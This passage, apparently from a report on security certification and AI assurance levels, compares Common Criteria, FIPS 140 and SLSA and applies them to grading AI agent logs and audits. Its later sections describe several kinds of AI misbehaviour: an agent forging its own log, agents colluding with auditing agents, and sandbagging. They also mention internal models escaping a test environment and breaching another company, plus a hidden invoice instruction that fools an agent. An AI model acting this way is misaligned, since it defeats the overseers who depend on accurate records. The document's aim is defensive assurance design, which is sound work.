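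A certificate also covers only one version of the product. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned of a critical vulnerability in a certified Cisco router and advised users to install a newer version, noting that the newer version had no certificate. It had given the same advice about a Citrix product in May. Operators then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that nobody has evaluated.

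Makers can extend a certificate to cover small changes through a maintenance update. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that were public before the product was certified. Several others described a vulnerability as outside the evaluated boundary, but the reasons appear only in a report that is not public.

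The product also has to run in the configuration that the laboratory tested. A certified smartcard, the Athena IDProtect, used a certified cryptographic library with two sets of functions, one described as secure and the other as fast. According to the library's security target, the fast functions had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The researchers who broke the card concluded that its developers had probably used the fast functions by mistake. The library's certificate was accurate, but it did not help the card's users because the card's developers had not followed its conditions.

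### The Windows 2000 dispute

Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Microsoft had spent three years and millions of dollars on it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). The certificate applied to three editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one specific hotfix.

Many security experts thought Windows was badly insecure, and the certificate seemed to contradict them. The best-known response was *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, an essay by Johns Hopkins University researcher Jonathan Shapiro. The laboratory had evaluated Windows mainly against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes that a system's users are well managed and not hostile. *Justifying the Common Criteria Security Evaluation*, a Slashdot post by lewko, summarised Shapiro's conclusion that Microsoft had paid for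 documents showing that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements, and that readers could be reasonably confident it met them.

Shapiro also blamed the scheme's language. The profile's stated use is in environments with a "moderate" level of risk. In a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), Shapiro called that word unfortunate and described a tendency towards "grade inflation", in which people in the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated what the levels achieved because they worried that assurance would look impossibly hard.

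The blog post *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) replied that people often misunderstand and overstate what an EAL shows about a product's security. It added that protection profiles were optional and took independent groups a long time to write, so fewer existed than the standard's designers had probably expected. Microsoft presented the evaluation as one part of security, alongside good code, testing and a process for patching flaws.

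The reply is fair to the standard, but it concedes Shapiro's main point, since a buyer facing hostile users still needed different requirements. The simplest remedy is to print the requirements next to the level. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course that uses the case, says the rating is most accurately written "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials first. A buyer looking up CAPP would at least find its assumption about users.

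### Do higher levels go with fewer vulnerabilities?

Janovsky and colleagues studied the question statistically, using 5,356 certificates, of which 1,631 were active and the rest archived. Their software matched each product's name and version to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for a sample of 100 products and found 89% of them correct.

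The software linked 362 products to 3,114 vulnerabilities. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified. Some makers may already have patched them, but the public documents do not show which patches a certified product includes.

The researchers compared each product's EAL with the number and average severity of the vulnerabilities disclosed while its certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The correlation with average severity was −0.28, meaning that products with higher EALs tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. Products with more demanding vulnerability analysis also tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (−0.34) and very slightly fewer of them (−0.08).

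These results give modest support to the idea that deeper evaluation prevents the worst flaws. But they don't show that the evaluation caused the difference, because products with high and low levels tend to be of different kinds. The severity figure also comes from a small part of the data, since severity can only be averaged for products with at least one known vulnerability. A product with no known vulnerabilities may have attracted little attention from researchers.

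The analysis leaves out smartcards, a category in which high levels are common. Smartcard makers seldom report flaws to the database, and the software found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the category. One was ROCA, a weakness in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys, which let attackers recover private keys. Patel notes that some of the affected chips had been analyzed and certified as resistant to attackers with high potential.

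The case also shows how hard it can be to trace a flaw through certified components. In June 2017 an incident report to all EU members named two affected products. It did not name Estonia's national identity card, because the card used a different chip with the same faulty library. The Estonian government received the information only in September, shortly before an election in which citizens could vote online with the card. Janovsky and colleagues later used their software to link ROCA directly to 16 certificates, and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

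### Basic, substantial and high in the EU

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three assurance levels that its certification schemes can use, based mainly on the attacks a product should withstand:

- Basic covers known basic risks. The evaluator must at least review the technical documentation, and a scheme may allow makers to assess their own products.
- Substantial covers known risks and attackers with limited skills and resources. The evaluator checks for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether the security functions work.
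- High covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The evaluator must also carry out penetration tests, which are attempts to break in.

The first scheme under the Act, the EUCC, applies these levels to Common Criteria. It offers certificates only at the substantial and high levels, and it doesn't allow self-assessment. A product with VAN.1 or VAN.2 is certified as substantial, and one with VAN.3 or above as high.

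EAL4 and EAL7 therefore both lead to the label "high". On the scoring table, the easiest successful attack on one product might score 14 points, while the other product withstands every attack scoring below 25. The simpler label helps a buyer who only needs to know whether a product passes a legal threshold, but it leaves out most of the detail in the finer scale. Certificates still include that detail. The sec-certs register *Common Criteria* lists EUCC certificates from 2026 for identity-document software with labels such as EAL4+ and EAL5+.

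The definitions may change. ENISA's *Documents*, a list of publications from the EU's cybersecurity agency, includes a May 2026 European Commission presentation on a proposed new certification framework.

### What transfers to AI systems

An evaluation under Common Criteria routinely takes months or years. If a company updates its AI agent every week, the certificate will describe a version that nobody uses any more. Cloud services make this worse, because the vendor runs the only copy and changes it continuously. Patel considers two alternatives. A laboratory could certify the process that produces each version and test a sample of versions, or certify a small core that rarely changes. Patel finds that neither yet works as a scheme, and each gives up part of what a certificate now means.

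According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing product certificates in 2019 because it saw product evaluation as less and less relevant compared with things like responding quickly to threats.

A more basic difficulty is the lack of a full specification. A functional requirement for encryption can list the permitted algorithms for an evaluator to test one by one, but nobody can write such a list for "the agent does not mislead customers". A model's behaviour also comes from training, so every retraining produces a new version whose behaviour the old tests may not cover.

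Common Criteria therefore fits the ordinary software around an AI model much better than the model itself. Makers can specify how the mail gateway, the authorisation server and the approval step behave, and these components may change less often than the model. A laboratory could evaluate them together and leave the model outside the boundary. The security target should assume that the model may try to get around the controls, because assuming that it won't would repeat the mistake with the camera. Such a certificate would support claims about approvals and records, but not about how the model behaves within its permissions.

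Attack scoring could also apply to the model. ISO (2022) distinguishes specification-based evaluation from attack-based evaluation, which needs only a definition of a successful attack. Suppose a proficient person, using public information and a free account, takes five days to find a prompt that makes an agent email a confidential file. Time scores 1, expertise 3 and everything else 0, so the total of 4 would fail every level. However, the scoring measures an attacker's effort, so it misses the important case of an agent that breaks its rule when nobody is attacking it.

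A relying party needs to know whether the version in use was the one the laboratory evaluated. Patel recommends that products include a command that reports whether they are running in the certified configuration. For an AI agent, remote attestation of the model, its instructions and its tool settings could provide this information if the company hosting the model cooperated. If the firm changed models on 12 March, the auditor could then tell which of the month's emails came from the evaluated version.

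## FIPS 140 and SLSA: levels that grade what an attacker could do

An EAL indicates how closely a laboratory examined a product. Two other widely used schemes grade what an attacker would have to do to steal a key or fake a record. FIPS 140 is a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for devices and programs that hold secret keys, such as the key that signs an agent's log. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for records that show where software came from.

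### The module and its boundary

FIPS 140 rates cryptographic modules, such as a USB key, a chip in a server or a software library. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the newest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140, defines a module as a set of components that carry out security functions inside an explicit perimeter called the cryptographic boundary.

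Firm B might keep its log-signing key in such a device. Its logging program would send the device the hash of each new entry, and the device would return a signature without releasing the key. The boundary includes the device but not the logging program, so a FIPS level would measure how hard it is to steal the key, but not whether the program sent the hash of a true entry.

The current version of the standard is FIPS 140-3. Its text, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), runs to only a few pages because it takes its detailed requirements from the ISO/IEC standard. The requirements fall into eleven areas:

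- the module's specification
- its interfaces
- roles, services and authentication
- software and firmware security
- the operating environment
- physical security
- non-invasive security, which concerns attacks such as measuring a chip's power use
- the management of keys and other sensitive data
- self-tests
- life-cycle assurance, from design to delivery
- the mitigation of other attacks

Accredited laboratories test the modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the test reports and issue the certificates. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes how the tests work. Each requirement becomes a statement that must be true of the module, followed by the documents the vendor must supply and the checks the tester must perform. The laboratory tests an algorithm by comparing its outputs with known answers. For physical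 tests, the manual suggests tools such as utility knives, dental picks, a hammer and a heat gun.

FIPS 140 validation mostly tests whether a module conforms to a fixed list of requirements. A Common Criteria evaluator, by contrast, searches for weaknesses and scores the effort each attack took. NIST warns that conformity to FIPS 140-3 does not ensure that a module is secure. US federal agencies must nevertheless use validated modules wherever they need cryptography, and the manual treats data encrypted without a validated module as plaintext.

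### Four levels

The levels differ most visibly in how they deal with someone who has physical access to the device. The middle column below draws on two company summaries, Intertek's *FIPS 140-3 is the de-facto standard to certify cryptography* and SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*.

| Level | Main requirements | What a thief faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and production-grade components | No special physical barrier |
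| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and authentication by role | The thief may get in but should leave marks |
| 3 | Tamper-resistant hardware, and authentication of individual users | A casing built to resist opening |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion and of abnormal voltage or temperature, followed by erasure of sensitive data | The thief must reach the key before the device erases it |

Voltage and temperature matter because a chip can malfunction outside its normal range. For example, an attacker who briefly cuts the power may make the chip skip a security check.

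All four levels use the same cryptographic techniques, so a higher level does not mean stronger encryption. A signature from a Level 1 device looks just like one from a Level 4 device. Someone who receives Firm B's log can't tell from the signatures how well the firm protected the key, so the firm has to name the device and its certificate.

A 2007 draft of FIPS 140-3 had five levels. NIST (2009) went back to four in its revised draft, removed the requirement for a formal model from Level 4, and capped software-only modules at Level 2.

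### How eleven ratings become one

The laboratory rates each area separately, and the module's overall level is the lowest rating in any area that applies. NIST's *Certificate #5291*, for the YubiKey 5, a small security key that people plug into a computer, shows the result:

| Areas | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical security | Level 3 |
| Operating environment, non-invasive security, other attacks | Not applicable |
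| The remaining seven areas | Level 2 |
| Overall | Level 2 |

The three areas that do not apply are excluded, and the lowest of the other eight ratings is 2, so the overall level is 2. It would stay at 2 if physical security were raised to Level 4, or even if every area but one were raised above 2.

The rule makes sense because an attacker can choose where to attack. If a device had a Level 4 casing and Level 1 authentication, a thief would try to log in rather than break the casing. Averaging the two levels would overstate the device's security.

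But the rule doesn't cover areas marked not applicable. NIST's *Certificate #5302* (2026) gives the YubiHSM 2, a device for servers from the same company, an overall rating of Level 3 and marks non-invasive security as not applicable. A buyer worried about attackers measuring the device's power use would learn nothing about that risk from the overall level.

Both certified levels also hold only when the user has configured the device as its security policy specifies and runs it in its approved mode. Neither certificate gives assurance about keys that come from outside the device. If Firm B created its signing key on an ordinary laptop and loaded it into the YubiHSM 2, a copy might still be on the laptop, and anyone who found it could sign a false log without the device.

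### Changing a validated module

A certificate covers particular versions, as under Common Criteria, but FIPS 140 has a more detailed system for changes. The May 2025 edition of the manual lists twelve kinds of submission. These four show how the treatment depends on the change:

| Change | What the laboratory does | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on security | Confirms this and repeats the affected tests | Same certificate and expiry date |
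| Repair of a publicly listed vulnerability | Confirms that the vendor changed nothing unrelated and runs a shortened set of tests | Same certificate and expiry date, but the old version normally comes off it |
| Less than 30% of security features | Checks the module against all current guidance and runs the full set of repeat tests | New certificate, normally for five years |
| Larger changes, or a higher level in any area | Tests it as a new module | New certificate, normally for five years |

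The laboratory reports the percentage changed separately for algorithms, sensitive data, services, self-tests and security states, and has to explain why the module stays under the limit. Changing two of ten approved services counts as 20%. This is easy to calculate, but it ignores how much each change matters. Rewriting just the signing service in that example could undermine the module but would count as only 10%. An AI model has no comparable list of features to count.

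The Cisco router's owners had a fixed version with no certificate. The route for repairs is meant to be quick, so users should spend less time in that position. But on a strict reading of the manual, a repaired module counts as no protection until the laboratory and the government finish their checks.

Modules validated at the same level can also have received different amounts of checking. To shorten a long queue, NIST introduced interim validations, which rely more on the laboratory's work and get less government review. They last two years instead of five.

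### From 140-2 to 140-3

NIST approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019 to replace the 2001 version, FIPS 140-2, and testing under it began in September 2020. With some exceptions, NIST stopped taking new 140-2 submissions in April 2022. Under NIST's timetable, existing 140-2 certificates stayed active until 21 September 2026 and then moved to a Historical list. Agencies can keep using modules on that list, but only in existing systems. An agency buying for a new system in December 2026 should therefore look for a 140-3 certificate.

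The requirements are still changing. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists a new version of the official guidance dated 20 November 2026, with a new item on environmental testing. Guidance from April recommends testing physical sources of randomness under several operating conditions, which becomes compulsory after 31 December 2026. Two devices at the same level may therefore have passed different tests, depending on when their vendors submitted them.

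ISO and IEC published their new edition in February 2025, but NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* still refers to the 2012 edition. The new edition adds a definition relevant to AI, that of an attestation record, which a module generates so that an outsider can check its identity, software and settings. An auditor could use such a record to check that Firm B's device was running the validated version in March.

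### Build provenance and who could forge it

FIPS 140 levels concern the theft or misuse of keys, while SLSA levels concern false statements about software. A build platform turns source code into the package that users install, and build provenance is a record of that step. It typically gives the package's hash, the build platform, the source code and the build instructions.

Suppose Firm B buys its approval step from a software vendor. Before installing the package, Firm B computes its hash, checks that it matches the one in the provenance, and verifies the provenance's signature. It then checks that the build platform and source repository are the ones it expects. This last check is needed because an attacker can build a malicious package from their own repository and get genuine provenance for it, so the package would pass the other checks.

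SLSA's *Build* track has levels from 0 to 3. The easiest way to understand them is to ask who could still produce false provenance:

| Level | What exists | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No provenance | Nobody, since there is nothing to forge |
| L1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned | Anyone who can replace the file |
| L2 | Provenance generated and signed by a hosted build platform | Someone who controls the build steps, or the platform's operator |
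| L3 | The same, from a hardened platform | Someone who breaks into the platform, or its operator |

L1 is mainly useful against mistakes, such as releasing a package from the wrong version of the code. SLSA describes L1 provenance as "trivial to bypass or forge". At L2, the signature protects against tampering after the build. If someone swaps the package on a download server, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed provenance.

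But the vendor's build instructions are a program, and at L2 that program may be able to reach the signing key. An attacker who inserts a malicious instruction could then sign provenance that names the wrong source. An L3 platform keeps the key away from the build steps and isolates builds from one another, so the attacker has to compromise the platform itself. No level protects against the platform's operator, so everyone who relies on L3 provenance has to trust that company.

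Levels do not pass from a package to its components. An L3 package can contain a hundred libraries with no provenance at all.

### Why the fourth level went, and what replaced it

The first version of SLSA had a single set of four levels that covered both the source code and the build. The top level required two people to review every change. It also required a hermetic build, one that declares all its inputs beforehand and fetches nothing else from the network.

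Version 1.0 split SLSA's levels into tracks. The SLSA project says tracks recognise progress in one aspect of security "without blocking on an unrelated aspect". Before the split, a programmer working alone could use an excellent build platform and still never reach Level 4, because that level required a second reviewer. Version 1.0 included only a build track and removed the requirements for source code. At the time, the project said it planned to add a source track and a fourth build level.

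SLSA 1.2 added a source track with its own four levels. At Level 1, the code is under version control. Level 2 covers the preservation of history and the provenance of each revision. Level 3 adds technical controls that the system enforces continuously, and Level 4 brings back review by two people.

The build track still ends at L3, which leaves out the strongest check on a build platform: having someone else repeat the build from the same source and see whether the result is identical. The old Level 4 encouraged such reproducible builds, which would let a buyer detect false provenance even if it came from the platform's operator.

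Few buyers want to examine all this evidence themselves. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary, a signed statement in which a verifier records which package it checked, which policy it applied, whether the package passed, and which levels the package reached. A buyer can rely on the summary without seeing the underlying provenance. This helps when a vendor wants to keep its source repository private, but the buyer must also trust the verifier's competence and signing key. SLSA recommends a format for these summaries but doesn't require it, so two organisations that follow the specification may be unable to read each other's summaries.

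### Malware with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that one of these packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. The attackers got TanStack's own release pipeline to build and publish the malware, and the pipeline issued valid provenance for it.

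The SANS Internet Storm Center calls this the first documented attack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, in which malware carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The attack also reached packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral. According to the security company Wiz, the part of the malware that steals passwords and keys did not work in the Mistral versions because the attackers' code reassembled it incorrectly.

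Three weeks later the same thing happened to Red Hat. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team traced the attack to a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account. The attacker used it to add code outside the normal branches, which bypassed review, and then triggered Red Hat's own workflows to build and publish the code. The attack affected at least 32 packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. The provenance was accurate, since Red Hat's pipeline had built the packages.

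Build provenance records where a package came from. It doesn't establish whether the code is safe, whether the company meant to release it, or whether the person who started the build was who they appeared to be. L3 makes provenance very hard to falsify, but neither attack required falsifying it.

Buyers might have stopped the Red Hat packages by also requiring a verification summary for Source Level 4, which the malicious code should have failed because no second person had reviewed it. Even then, a summary would only have shown that a review took place. The provenance was still of some use after the attack, since investigators could trace it back to the pipeline and code they needed to examine.

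### Signed AI models

The closest existing use of these ideas in AI is model signing. A trained model is a set of files, mostly long lists of numbers called weights. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, which also hosts SLSA, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing these files. The tool hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again and check whether any have changed since the publisher signed the model.

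By SLSA's test, a publisher's signature on a model excludes a forger who controls a download site, but it doesn't exclude the publisher, who can sign any files. The signature also doesn't show how the publisher made the model. Provenance for a model would have to name the training data, the training code and any earlier model the developer started from, and a training platform outside the developer's control would have to issue it. Repeating the training to check this provenance is rarely practical, because training a large model is expensive and small differences in the order of calculations can produce different weights.

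The lesson of the TanStack attack applies even more strongly to AI models. An expert can find malicious code by reading a suspicious package, but nobody can read a model's weights and rule out a hidden behaviour that a developer or an attacker trained into it.

Model signing could still help with the March claim if Firm B runs the model on its own servers, because the auditor can compare the signed hashes with a remote attestation of what the servers loaded. If Firm B uses a model over the internet, it never receives the files, so it can't check them against the signature and again depends on the company that hosts the model.

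### The three designs applied to an agent's log

An assessor could model a grade for Firm B's log on any of the three schemes. A grade modeled on Common Criteria would depend on how deeply a laboratory had examined the logging software. One modeled on FIPS 140 would depend on what a thief would need to do to get the signing key, and one modeled on SLSA would depend on who could write a false entry.

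SLSA's levels translate most directly. A log that the agent writes itself is like L1 provenance, because the agent can put anything in it. If a separate logging service signs the entries, but the agent runs on the same machine and can reach the key, the log resembles L2. It resembles L3 once the agent can't reach the key and the service records its own observations. Then only whoever runs the service can still forge the log. If Firm B runs it, reaching L3 does little for a customer who suspects the firm as well as its agent.

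The three designs protect against different failures:

| Failure | Depth of scrutiny | Attacker resisted | Forger excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logging program drops entries when its disk is full | Deep examination may find the bug | No help | No help |
| A thief extracts the signing key and signs a false log | Helps if the laboratory tried such attacks | Direct protection | Fails, because it relies on the key being secret |
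| The agent writes a false approval into its log | Helps only if the security target rules this out | No help, because the device signs whatever it receives | Direct protection |
| The agent sends an email by a route that the log does not cover | No help | No help | No help |

Only a second writer deals with the last row.

For most claims about AI agents, the design borrowed from SLSA should come first, because whoever runs the agent usually has the strongest motive to falsify the log. FIPS 140 mostly treats a module's operator as the person responsible for protecting the information rather than as a potential attacker. An authorised operator can use even a Level 4 device to sign a false log without tampering with its casing.

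Physical security levels matter when the audited party has the device but must not control it. A regulator checking a limit on AI training might place a sealed recorder in a company's data centre, containing a key that belonged to the regulator. The company's staff would then have months of unsupervised access in which they could try to steal the key, so whether the recorder was worth installing could depend on whether it met Level 2 or Level 4.

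The designs also depend on one another. The claim that an agent could not have forged its log is true only if the signing key is safe and the logging software works as its maker describes. Before accepting a level that rules out forgery, an assessor should ask what protects the key and who has examined the software.

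## Levels proposed for AI, and whether one number is enough

The schemes described so far grade a product, a device or a software package. Proposals for AI in 2026 also grade other things, including an audit of a whole company. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The safety of these companies depends on many models, data centres and internal decisions.

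### Right about the part, wrong about the company

The AALs are meant to rule out what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors. An auditor makes one by examining part of a company correctly and then drawing a false conclusion about the whole. There are at least four kinds:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines a well-controlled public chatbot and misses an internal research model with wider permissions.
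- Configuration drift: the auditor tests a model with certain filters and tools. A week later the company relaxes a filter or adds a tool, and the results no longer describe the system in use.
- Non-compositional safety: each part is safe, but the assembly is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm inside an agent that chains together many tool calls.
- Boundary mismatch: the company protects its public interface well but leaves the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

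### The four AI Assurance Levels

The table lists the levels with their cost and readiness estimates from January 2026. An API is the interface other programs use to access a model.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews with key staff | Now |
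| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking for models that underperform on purpose | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, decisions and safety-related internal messages | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
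| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and short-notice visits to sites | Checks by several independent teams, who destroy hardware samples to look for tampering; bounties for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues consider the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

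The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. The audit can reveal a model that writes working attack code in a standard test, or a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents. It will miss undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to draw out. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through the API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This has the same negative form as a limited assurance conclusion under ISAE 3000. But Brundage and colleagues concede that work at this level would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

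At AAL-2 the auditors use the company's documents as a guide but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They also check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed, which rules out some configuration drift. They could report, for example, that they reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its release procedure for one product. An AAL-2 audit can uncover negligence and cherry-picked test results. But the auditors still assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

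An AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does, and someone other than the company has to pay for it. The auditors could state that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. They should detect most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties. Someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would therefore still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

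AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a sceptic such as a rival government. Auditors could confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on training its models for dangerous tasks, despite attempts to evade the checks. They should find even fairly small hidden training runs. Evasion would still be possible through a method that none of the designers had thought of, or through an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

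### How far the audits of 2026 got

AAL-1 is the only level anyone has clearly reached. In January, Brundage and colleagues placed some very recent assessments at that level. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compared it to the outside evaluations AI companies already used.

Later engagements are harder to assign a level. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two in which outside evaluators worked inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In March, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal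 models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The evaluators saw live systems or internal evidence that an AAL-1 auditor might never see. But AAL-2, as defined above, requires months of work across several departments, so neither engagement reached it.

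AVERI, the institute that Brundage launched in January, ran a pilot that is even harder to grade. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts that nobody had used before. Hardware attestation let both sides approve the test code before the encrypted prompts and model weights entered a protected part of Google's machines. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Hardware attestation is one of the methods listed for AAL-4, yet AVERI used it for a narrow test of a single model. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

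The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement. That could give auditors the time AAL-2 requires, but more access may make them less independent. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo says auditors mainly need access to people, but those given a desk and invited to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Under the AALs, access and independence rise together, but they may not in an embedded assessment.

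*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found that more than 66% of them were concepts or proposals. It also judged that the audits as a group were closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

### Grading one safeguard or one system

*R-BED* grades a single safeguard on four levels: present, designed, observed and independently verified. An invented example illustrates how much testing the third level can require. A customer-service agent may issue refunds up to a limit, and a check on the server is supposed to block larger ones whatever the model writes. The team decides in advance that the check may fail in at most 10% of attempts, and that the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate must be below 10%.

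The team then forces 25 over-limit refunds, and none goes through. This is not enough, because when a test produces no failures in n attempts, the upper end of the interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 13.7% for 25 attempts. An independent reviewer later tries 60 times, again without a failure, and the upper end falls to 6.0%. If someone had already reviewed the check's design, the check would have stayed at "designed" after the first test and could reach "verified" after the second. Stricter thresholds need far more testing. For a limit of one failure in a thousand, even a slightly more lenient calculation requires 2,995 attempts without a failure.

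*R-BED* also handles configuration drift by listing the components each piece of evidence depends on. In the refund example, a major change to the model invalidates the test of the refund limit, while a small correction to the agent's instructions leaves all the evidence valid. The ladder is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

A third scheme rates a whole AI system. The method of Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, has an assessor interview the people who built and use the system, then collect its data, code and documents. The assessor grades every stage of the work, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system. The system as a whole then gets one of four ratings:

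1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. Access was adequate and the system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. Access was adequate and the system follows best practice.

Only the first rating concerns the evidence. The others are verdicts on the system, so a rating of 4 does not imply better evidence than a rating of 2.

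Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's retired document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems. For example, the company had built the tagging tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI. But the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation, so they tested only the half of the method that concerns process.

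The three schemes therefore answer different questions:

| Scheme | What it grades | Meaning of the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | An audit of a company | The conclusion should hold even if the company tries to deceive the auditors |
| *R-BED* ladder | One safeguard | An independent party has verified the evidence that it works |
| Kim and colleagues | One AI system | The system follows best practice, and the assessor had enough access to judge |

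### Three grades for one audit

An AAL combines an audit's length, access, scope and independence in one number. The 2026 pilots went further on some of these than on others, so they are hard to assign to a level. *R-BED* avoids part of the problem by recording the tester's independence separately, and it rules out a total score for a system.

Ghanem and Al-Bander go further and split independence into three axes, each graded from 0 to 3. Their scheme covers audits of AI agents, including audits done by AI agents. The principal axis (P) concerns who controls the auditor. The substrate axis (S) concerns the components the auditor shares with the audited agent, such as the underlying model, tools and safety filters. The evidence axis (E) uses the grade for records introduced earlier, and an audit's E grade is that of the weakest record its conclusions depend on.

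| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs the agent cannot alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with outside witnesses |
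| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component; fixed checks that anyone can repeat; independent access to the data | Records from attested hardware |

Traditional auditing rules cover only the principal axis. The substrate axis matters because two systems built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, telling any AI that reads it to ignore a wrong price. If this fools a company's agent, it will probably also fool an auditing agent built on the same model. A human auditor who repeats the check shares no components with the company's agent, so the check counts as grade 3. If either side will not disclose what its agent runs on, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

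The overall grade is the lowest of the three because an attacker can choose where to attack, which is also the reasoning behind the overall level in FIPS 140. A company that wants a favourable opinion it doesn't deserve needs only one weak axis. An auditor it controls will sign anything, an auditor with the same blind spots will miss the fault, and falsified records will support whatever the company claims. If an auditor appointed by a regulator ran the company's own model on the agent's own reports, the overall grade would therefore be 0.

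The argument holds only if grade 2 on one axis is about as strong as grade 2 on another, and nothing guarantees this. If someone split one level of the principal axis into two, the overall grade of some audits would change even though the audits themselves had not.

### Grading the audit of a procurement agent

The worked example is an agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any that don't match. Ghanem and Al-Bander first grade three ways of auditing it.

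In configuration A, the agent writes a monthly report on its own work. All three grades are 0.

In configuration B, the company's internal audit team uses a second agent, built on the same model family, to review logs from the AI provider. The principal and evidence grades rise to 1, but despite the added expense, the overall grade stays at 0 because the substrate grade is 0.

In configuration C, the company pays an outside firm to repeat the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed set of rules. The procurement agent runs on attested hardware, and its actions go into a witnessed log. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, and the overall grade is 2. Better technology could not raise the overall grade to 3, because that would require someone other than the company to appoint and pay the auditor.

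To compare the configurations, Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine four faults that the agent has missed or concealed. A hidden instruction suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice carries altered payment details, an employee rewrites the log afterwards, or the agent secretly cooperates with an auditing agent. In their model, the chance that the audit catches and reports a fault is the product of three factors:

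- The chance that the auditor reports what it finds, which is 0, 60%, 90% or 100% for principal grades 0 to 3.
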